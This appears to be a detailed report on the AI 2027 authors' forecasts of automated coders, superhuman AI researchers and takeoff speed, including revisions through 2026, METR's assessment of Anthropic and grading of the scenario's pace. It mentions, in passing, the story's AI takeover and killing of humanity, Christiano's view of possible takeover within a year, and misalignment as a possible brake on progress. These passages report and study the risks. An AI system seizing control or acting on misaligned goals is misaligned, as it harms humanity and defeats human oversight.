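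The answer depends on β and on m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. In the median case m is 0.248, so effective compute must double about four times for taste to double once.

1. With everything else fixed, taste and therefore research effort grow as S^m.
2. Research effort divided by S^β is the growth rate of software efficiency, so that rate changes as S^(m−β).
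3. Taste doubles when S has grown by a factor of 2^(1/m).
4. Over that stretch, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m). The next doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last.

The authors call this ratio b. Below 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and above 1 each is slower. With β at 0.315 and m at 0.248, b is about 1.2. For the April takeoff forecast the authors put b at about 0.7. (They now give that forecast's r as 1.56 in one place and 2.77 in another, which corresponds to a b of 0.78 or 0.64. The r of about 4 implied by the guesses in *Takeoff Forecast* would make b 0.59.)

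The difference adds up quickly. Suppose the progress multiplier takes six months to double the first time.

| Doubling | Months at b = 0.7 | Months at b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Third | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Fifth | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| All five | about 17 | about 45 |

In both cases, research becomes 32 times as fast as it was at the start. Five further doublings would take less than three months at the old value and more than nine years at the new one.

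These calculations cover only taste. A full run of the model also includes a growing supply of chips and some further help from coding, so takeoff is faster than b alone suggests. But the calculations show why takeoff in the median case is now slower than the story's nine months.

The median is also close to the point where doublings stop getting longer, which is where m equals β. AIs would reach it if they improved at taste 27% faster than the authors assume. If they improved twice as fast, b would be about 0.78, near the slow end of the old range. In 38% of the model's simulations, each doubling is faster than the last, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as the old forecast.

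Most of the change in b comes from the estimate of how fast taste improves. In December 2025 the authors had no direct measurement of this, so they looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on various other measures and assumed that taste would improve at a similar rate.

The new model still gives a 38% chance that the whole takeoff, from superhuman coder to ASI, is at least as fast as the old median. (Taste alone speeds progress up in 38% of runs too, but that is a separate result.) The new model also makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely. The old forecast held computing power fixed, so progress could stall for decades if the feedback loop was weak. In the new one, AI can still reach superintelligence in that case because the supply of chips grows.

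Takeoff tends to be faster in runs where the superhuman coder arrives early. Among runs that reach it in 2027, 35% have a b below the old median value, twice the share among all runs. Some parameter settings strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the coder arrives. The authors also assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding probably improve quickly at taste. So the later median for the coder does not rule out the story's sequence, and the story's takeoff would have become more plausible if its date for the coder had been right.

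The date takeoff starts also affects how long it lasts. When Kwa changed only how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier, the takeoff in his run lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four. A member of the team attributed this mainly to the later start, since computing power in the model grows more slowly by then.

### What Lifland and Kokotajlo changed by hand

Lifland started from the model's median for the AC, late 2030, and moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for possible mistakes and limitations that nobody had found yet. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April and was glad he had. This one was smaller because he trusted the new model more, as the team had tested it more thoroughly. He also worried that a shortage of good training data, which the model does not represent separately, could slow progress. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

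For takeoff he adjusted in the other direction.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

The model leaves out AI speeding up the design and production of chips, or the economy as a whole. Lifland thought this could make a substantial difference within a year or so, and was most likely to shorten takeoffs that would otherwise be slow. Companies with huge amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He thought the model's unknown errors probably meant that real takeoffs would be slower than it predicts, but he gave more weight to these reasons to expect faster ones. The median run takes about five years from AC to ASI, while Lifland's own median was about two years and Kokotajlo's about a year and a half.

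These adjustments are sizeable, and for takeoff they undo part of the model's result. Lifland gives reasons for the direction of each adjustment, but he chose the sizes by judgement, as he did in April.

Kokotajlo found it harder to decide whether his forecast should be earlier or later than the model's. In the version of the post on the group's blog, he keeps the model's median date and widens the range. In another published copy, he pushes everything back a year, which puts the AC in 2030 and the SAR in 2031. In both, he gives a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI still does not exist in 2050.

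His intuition was that the AC was no more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five. He expected roughly the story's sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later and without one company so far ahead. But he trusted the model more than this intuition, and thought later dates were the more cautious choice. He also had some private information that pointed to earlier dates.

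He also shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He doubted the model's link between early automated coders and fast takeoffs, because if automated coders arrived late, there would be far more chips for AIs to use immediately.

As a rough check, Kokotajlo also looked at revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Lifland gave this method much less weight because fast-growing companies normally slow down as they get bigger, and because the result depends on whose revenue is extrapolated. Its agreement with the model's dates is therefore modest support at best.

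### Objections to the time-horizon trend

Many objections to the model concern its first stage. Kwa questioned what a time horizon of several years means. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do so with much less feedback. He thought even a three-year horizon was far longer than an AI would need for coding to stop being the bottleneck.

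The team answered that the model uses horizons only to estimate the effective compute needed for an AC, and that another method could replace them. Kokotajlo agreed that a 125-year requirement was too high and used a lower one himself. This confines the problem to one part of the model, but that part largely determines the AC date. In Kokotajlo's version, replacing the accelerating horizon curve with a steady one moves the AC date from 2029 to 2034. If horizons doubled every four months, as they had more recently, even the steady curve would give 2030.

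One commenter thought the recent pace could not last because companies had been rapidly expanding costly methods from a small base, such as training AIs by trial and error on tasks, and would soon run out of room to do so. Kokotajlo leaned towards a similar explanation of the recent speedup. Lifland replied that his median doubling time of 5.5 months already allowed for this, since it was slower than the recent trend.

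Another critic argued that the authors should extend the trend over calendar time until shortly before the AC. Computer chips had improved steadily for decades, and time predicted their progress slightly better than cumulative investment did. A forecaster in 1990 who adjusted for changes in investment would probably have done worse than one who just extended the trend. But if a collapse in investment would break the trend, as this critic accepted, a moderate slowdown should at least bend it. Nagy and colleagues had compared 62 technologies and found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two methods usually agree while inputs grow steadily, so past data provide little evidence about which to trust when growth slows.

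Kwa responded by building a model without time horizons. It has only eight parameters and uses nearly the same equation for software efficiency. Automation follows Amdahl's law, so the tasks left to humans limit the speedup. Kwa deliberately made the conservative assumptions that AI never automates all of the research and that progress gets no boost from accelerating time horizons or superhuman taste.

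METR reports that in the median run of the simplified model, 99% of AI research is automated in 2032. Most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concluded that the larger model's findings hold up fairly well when it is simplified, and that very powerful AI could arrive on a medium timescale even without fast feedback from research taste.

This is useful support for the rough date, but it isn't independent, because Kwa took his inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around. He wrote the whole thing in about 15 hours and couldn't test it on earlier years, when there was little automation to measure. Lifland thought the simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than the model's output suggested.

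They also disagreed about what would replace time horizons. Kwa preferred direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work, and argued that even rough guesses were evidence against the latest dates. If AI had automated at most 20% of research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, that rise was too steep for an AC to arrive only in the late 2040s. Lifland thought there was too little evidence about the current speedup or its trend to conclude that. After discussing it, both thought direct estimates could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo would also have preferred to extend a trend in coding uplift if anyone had collected reliable data every six months.

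### A first measurement of research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since measured part of the quantity that the takeoff result depends on. They gave AIs eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote the code in every run and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

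At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions as the AIs, and the best human attempt set the standard. An AI that matched that result in half the chip time got a multiplier of 2. This is close to what taste means in the AI Futures Model, where doubling taste doubles the progress a company gets from the same experiments.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best AIs had doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and every three months since then.

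Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. Their starting figure of 51% differs from the 38% of December 2025, so the 88% should not be compared with the 38%. They describe the results as naive extrapolations.

That caution is warranted, partly because the fast trend covers less than a year. The quality of the AIs' final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, showed no acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months. The AIs had become much quicker at matching an expert's result, but were not surpassing it at nearly the same rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which made the task more like real research. The multipliers roughly halved, although with so few problems this could be chance.

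The test also leaves out an important part of taste, choosing which problems to work on. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. In the best human runs, people measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. The study therefore gives reason to think that the December estimate of m was too low, but the jump to 88% depends on the assumption that progress on small problems with quick answers carries over to the work of a leading company.

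### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to a family of models in which he includes this one. He argues that they measure research in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

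The objection applies only partly to the AI Futures Model. The model has a separate variable for taste, because extra labour cannot make up for poor judgement, and it automates coding task by task. But effective compute drives improvements in both, so the range of things AIs can do and the amount of work they get out of each chip always rise together.

In Tadepalli's model, AI research keeps accelerating on fixed chips and staff only if AIs take over new tasks fast enough and the compute they need for each task also falls fast enough. If AIs only became more efficient, the tasks that still needed humans would limit the pace of research. A company whose AIs only learned new tasks would have to spread the same chips over more and more work.

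Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli's best estimate is 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty in both, he gets a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. His 49% doesn't correct the AI Futures Model's 38%, because his model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and has no separate variable for taste. But he too finds that the feedback loop is close to the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, where small errors in the inputs determine the result.

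In his simulations, the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress produce a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

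## The forecasts of 2026: medians move later, then earlier

At the start of 2026, newspapers reported that AI 2027 had postponed its date for the end of humanity. Ten months later, its authors forecast that AI would probably be able to do all AI research in 2027 after all. Both revisions were to forecasts of AI capabilities, and neither included a new date for the takeover.

### What the newspapers got wrong

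The news outlets made two other mistakes besides comparing the old modal year with the December 2025 model's result at median parameters. The AI Futures Project corrected these two in January. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also presented the default forecast on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the website calculated it from Lifland's parameters. Lifland expected later dates than Kokotajlo did, so the mix-up made the delay look longer. The group had explained on the website whose parameters it used, but has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's.

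Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "the end is coming later"), a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's article, gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It misdates the killing in the original story, putting it in the middle of the 2030s instead of mid-2030, but correctly notes that the new forecast has no date for the destruction of humanity. The December model's forecasts stop at superintelligence, so its later dates don't apply to a takeover.

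In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

Both medians for AGI did move later between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the group's own records, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's three and a half.

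Most of that change came before the new model was published, though the newspapers reported it all as a single decision. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to around 2030 by November. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, and to 2035 in November after seeing early results from the new model.

The delay was also small compared with the authors' earlier revisions. According to the group's records, Kokotajlo's median was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The 2030 figure was for a 50% chance of passing "the point of no return" by that year, which is closer to a forecast of takeover than of AGI. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024.

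### April: a faster trend

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier. Since the two milestones moved by similar amounts, the update mainly changed when they expected coding to be automated and hardly changed how fast they expected AI to progress afterwards.

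The main reason was the time-horizon trend. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the new version showed faster growth than the old one. New models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. In December both forecasters had used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo now shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. To see how much each change matters, suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

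| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Three years | 69 months |
| 4 months | Three years | 50 months |
| 4 months | One year | 44 months |

In this example the faster trend accounts for three-quarters of the change. Kokotajlo's actual median moved less, by about a year and a half, partly because he expects doublings to get shorter, which reduces all of these times. The shorter doubling time has better support than the lower requirement, because it is based on measurements rather than on his impression of one model. The lower requirement does partly answer Kwa's objection to a horizon of several years.

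The group also cited evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respect also kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner than the forecasters expected. The group gives this a little weight because, if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. The argument has some merit, but people who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to take jobs at these companies.

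### August: dating the automated coder from uplift

By August the forecasters were less happy with forecasting from time horizons, mainly because nobody knows what horizon an AC needs or whether doublings get easier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to forecast when an AC will arrive, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue, and combined them with the time-horizon method.

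Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the gain above 1. They assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an AC. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at AC and d is the doubling time in months, the time left is

d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

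Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The answer changes a lot with the starting uplift and the doubling time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
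|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 months (May 2029) | 23 months (July 2028) |
| 2 | 21 months (May 2028) | 15 months (November 2027) |
| 4 | 13 months (September 2027) | 9 months (May 2027) |

The uplift needed at AC matters much less. It is 32 in the full AI Futures Model's median case, and using that instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where the requirement is far more uncertain.

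The full model adds effects missing from the simple version. As AIs approach AC, the gain doubles faster and faster, and AI also speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Growth in chips and staff varies over time instead of staying constant. With these effects and each forecaster's own adjustments included, the dates for AC were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
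|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ widely on the latest. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast with the group, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. One of his reasons was that poor judgement or misalignment, rather than a lack of technical skill, may hold AIs back, in which case the growth in uplift could slow.

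### Revenue, and three methods that agree

The revenue method works similarly. The AI Futures Project measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained. The forecasters extend that relationship, guess how much a company with an AC would earn, and project when revenue will reach that amount. They expect revenue growth to slow soon, so their median for the current rate is fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

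Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to coding ability. A company can earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers, or by raising its margins, without building a better AI. It is also hard to know how much a company would be earning when it no longer needs its programmers. The forecasters acknowledge these problems and give uplift the most weight.

All three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results, and he became slightly more confident. He also moved his date a month earlier because events seemed to be running at about 75% of the story's pace, which would put AC in mid-2027.

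The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three and the same model turns those inputs into dates. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, though the shared model could still be wrong.

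### A slower takeoff, and a faster one

The August version also simulates training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. Earlier versions left out the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This delay matters little today but becomes important once research is very fast. If AIs do research 25 times faster than humans, they do about four years' worth of human research during a two-month training run.

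Other changes had the opposite effect. Early results from P-Zero Research, which is preparing a test of research taste, suggested that AIs' research taste was improving faster than expected. Lifland therefore raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over a median one from 3.7 to 4.

Together, these small adjustments make taste improve about 16% faster. If everything else stays as it was in December, each doubling of taste takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of about 20%. A feedback loop based on taste alone would still slow down, but only slightly.

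The forecasters also fixed an error in how the model accounts for past progress. They had treated today's pace as the pace humans would manage without AI. If AI is already helping, software has been improving faster than they assumed, so every past gain in time horizon took more effective compute than they thought. Reaching AC will then take more effective compute too, so the old version's dates were too early.

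### Can employees judge their own speedup?

The simple uplift forecast depends heavily on what AI company employees say about their own work. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between estimates that vary widely. METR's study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's internal survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone is probably higher.

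Kokotajlo compared two Anthropic surveys to estimate the doubling time. The company's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date. If Anthropic had reached that level on its long-term trend, the same rise would have taken about a year, or 3.5 months per doubling. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

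Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean, so they may differ partly because of who answered and how Anthropic summarised the answers. This could make growth look faster or slower than it was. If heavy users benefit more from AI than their colleagues do, the earlier figure was too high for the whole staff and the true growth was even faster.

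The forecasters accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this hardly affects the doubling time unless the exaggeration has been growing. That is right if people overstate the gain by the same proportion each time, but a modest change in that proportion would matter. If the true figures were 1.2 and 2 instead of 1.25 and 4, the gain would have grown fivefold over the trend-adjusted year, with a doubling time of about 5.4 months, close to the figure Kokotajlo chose. Employees who rely on AI for more of their work each month may well find it harder to imagine how long the work would take without it.

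Another reason for caution is that METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

By autumn, the self-reports had become more extreme. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Putting an uplift of 12 into Kokotajlo's formula would place the AC only four months away. This is not a fair use of the number, because the polls covered people's work in general, but it shows how easily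 enthusiastic self-reports can lead to an early forecast under this method.

### As fast as is technically feasible

In August the group also decided that its forecast dates would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but in practice the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite.

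Such a date assumes that nothing deliberately slows progress, so it is not a forecast of when the milestone will actually arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AC by November 2027 on that assumption. Someone who agrees entirely with him about the technology, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AC past that date, should put the overall chance of AC by then at only 35%. That person's median is therefore later than his.

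The change also makes it harder to compare the April and August medians. Kokotajlo's AC date moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five or six. If either had previously allowed for slowdowns, even slightly, some of that movement reflects the new condition rather than an expectation of faster progress.

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, so the assumption was no longer hypothetical. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

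A pause delays the actual milestone but doesn't necessarily change a forecast of this kind. The length of the delay depends on what work stops. If a company stops all work for six months, an AC that was due in November 2027 arrives in about May 2028, or a little sooner if the company's supply of chips keeps growing during the pause. If it stops only its riskiest training and continues other research, the delay could be much shorter.

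The pauses of 2026 seem to have been limited. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's blog post *AI #195*. Neither company paused long enough to make the group's dates irrelevant, but a longer pause would. If no AC appeared by the end of 2027 after such a pause, that would not show that Kokotajlo had been wrong in August.

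The condition also suits the race ending, in which nobody slows down on purpose. If the world did slow down on purpose, it would no longer be following that ending, however the technology developed.

### November: the year 2027 returns

On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reported a much larger change. All six authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster of the three, had given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The six authors also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

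Lifland's forecast changed more. In August he expected the automated coder, a weaker milestone, around January 2030. Three months later he expected the stronger milestone at least two years before that date.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores rose about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but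 would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and his co-authors infer that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with the measured rate, which is 1.9 times the old one, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. In the scenario, AI doubles the overall pace in March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and his co-authors estimate that reality was about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

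This is also a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times more productive, because research needs chips as well as labour. If staff report a twelvefold gain while progress only doubles, they are overestimating the gain or running into other limits, and probably both.

The group's model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. So the authors tried several other ways to forecast an SAR.

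| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
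| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

In the last method, the authors ran their model many times and kept only the runs that matched the estimate. In those runs, AIs' research taste typically already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, which is why an SAR followed so soon. When they also required AI to be speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

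This is a reasonable way to bring new evidence into a model, but here it kept only the most extreme runs. If those runs matched because the model is wrong about something else, their later dates mean little. The authors were still trying to work out what had gone wrong. The simpler methods don't depend on the full model, but several use Anthropic's own figures, so they are not six independent confirmations.

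### How much weight the METR report can bear

METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the public report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including its confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

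METR's public estimate ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

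The guess that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration matters just as much. If the acceleration is 1.9 and AI is responsible for half of it, AI speeds up progress by 1.45 times. If AI's share is 80% but the acceleration is only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the figure is 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year. With the same share and an acceleration of 3, the top of the range, the figure is 2.6, and even the November forecast may be too cautious.

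METR found no bottleneck that looked likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. It also found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had so far done little fully autonomous work, whereas an SAR has to work without people. The report is strong evidence against the slowest forecasts, but going from a doubled pace to an SAR within about a year requires a further acceleration that nobody has observed.

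Zvi makes a similar judgement in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of an SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks the report should have surprised forecasters less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. That criticism applies to Lifland in particular, because his August median now seems slow to reflect evidence he already had.

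Zvi also reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. AI 2027's November forecasts covered only capabilities, not takeover. The team used the new dates to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and hopes the condition attached to its forecast will not be met.

### The medians from April 2025 to November 2026

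The published figures conflict in a few places. In April 2026 the group gave Lifland's previous AC median as early 2032 instead of mid-2032. It gave Kokotajlo's as late 2029, but one copy of the December post has 2030. The TED-AI dates for April 2026 come from subtracting a year and a half from the January dates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
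| April 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | AC, which replaces the stronger superhuman coder | Late 2029 or 2030 | Early or mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
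| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC, now assuming the fastest feasible progress | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR, on the same assumption | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR, now the main milestone, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI, on the same assumption | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all six authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all six authors) |

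## How fast events have moved against the scenario, and what a slower pace does to its dates

The authors also update their dates with a method that needs very little modelling. They compare real events with the scenario, estimate how fast events are moving relative to it, and shift the remaining dates to match. By this method, events moved at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace in 2025 and seemed to be moving somewhat faster by August 2026.

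### How the authors compute a pace

The AI Futures Project published the first grades in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, which is 1 if events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in the story the leading company is worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI had reached $500 billion by October, so a rise that takes two months in the story took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

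| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, though probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
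| Speedup of software research from AI | Rises during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start |

The group sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. It summarises this as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, while most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power.

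That is a sensible reason, but the choice affects the dates. An event that the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in December 2027 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in May 2027 at 84%.

Some of AI 2027's errors were common among forecasters. It overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated AI companies' revenue, as did respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. The respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the companies' combined revenue by about half.

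Growth in 80% time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the authors published. The authors have good reason to prefer the comparison with the model's run, because the graph contained the programming error described earlier. But a reader judging their public forecast would use the lower figure.

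### A late start can look like a slow pace

The speedup of software research from AI scored 17%, much worse than the other capability measures. One of the authors later explained that this score mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. They had assumed that AI was already speeding up research by more than it was. When they wrote the story, METR had not yet published a trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

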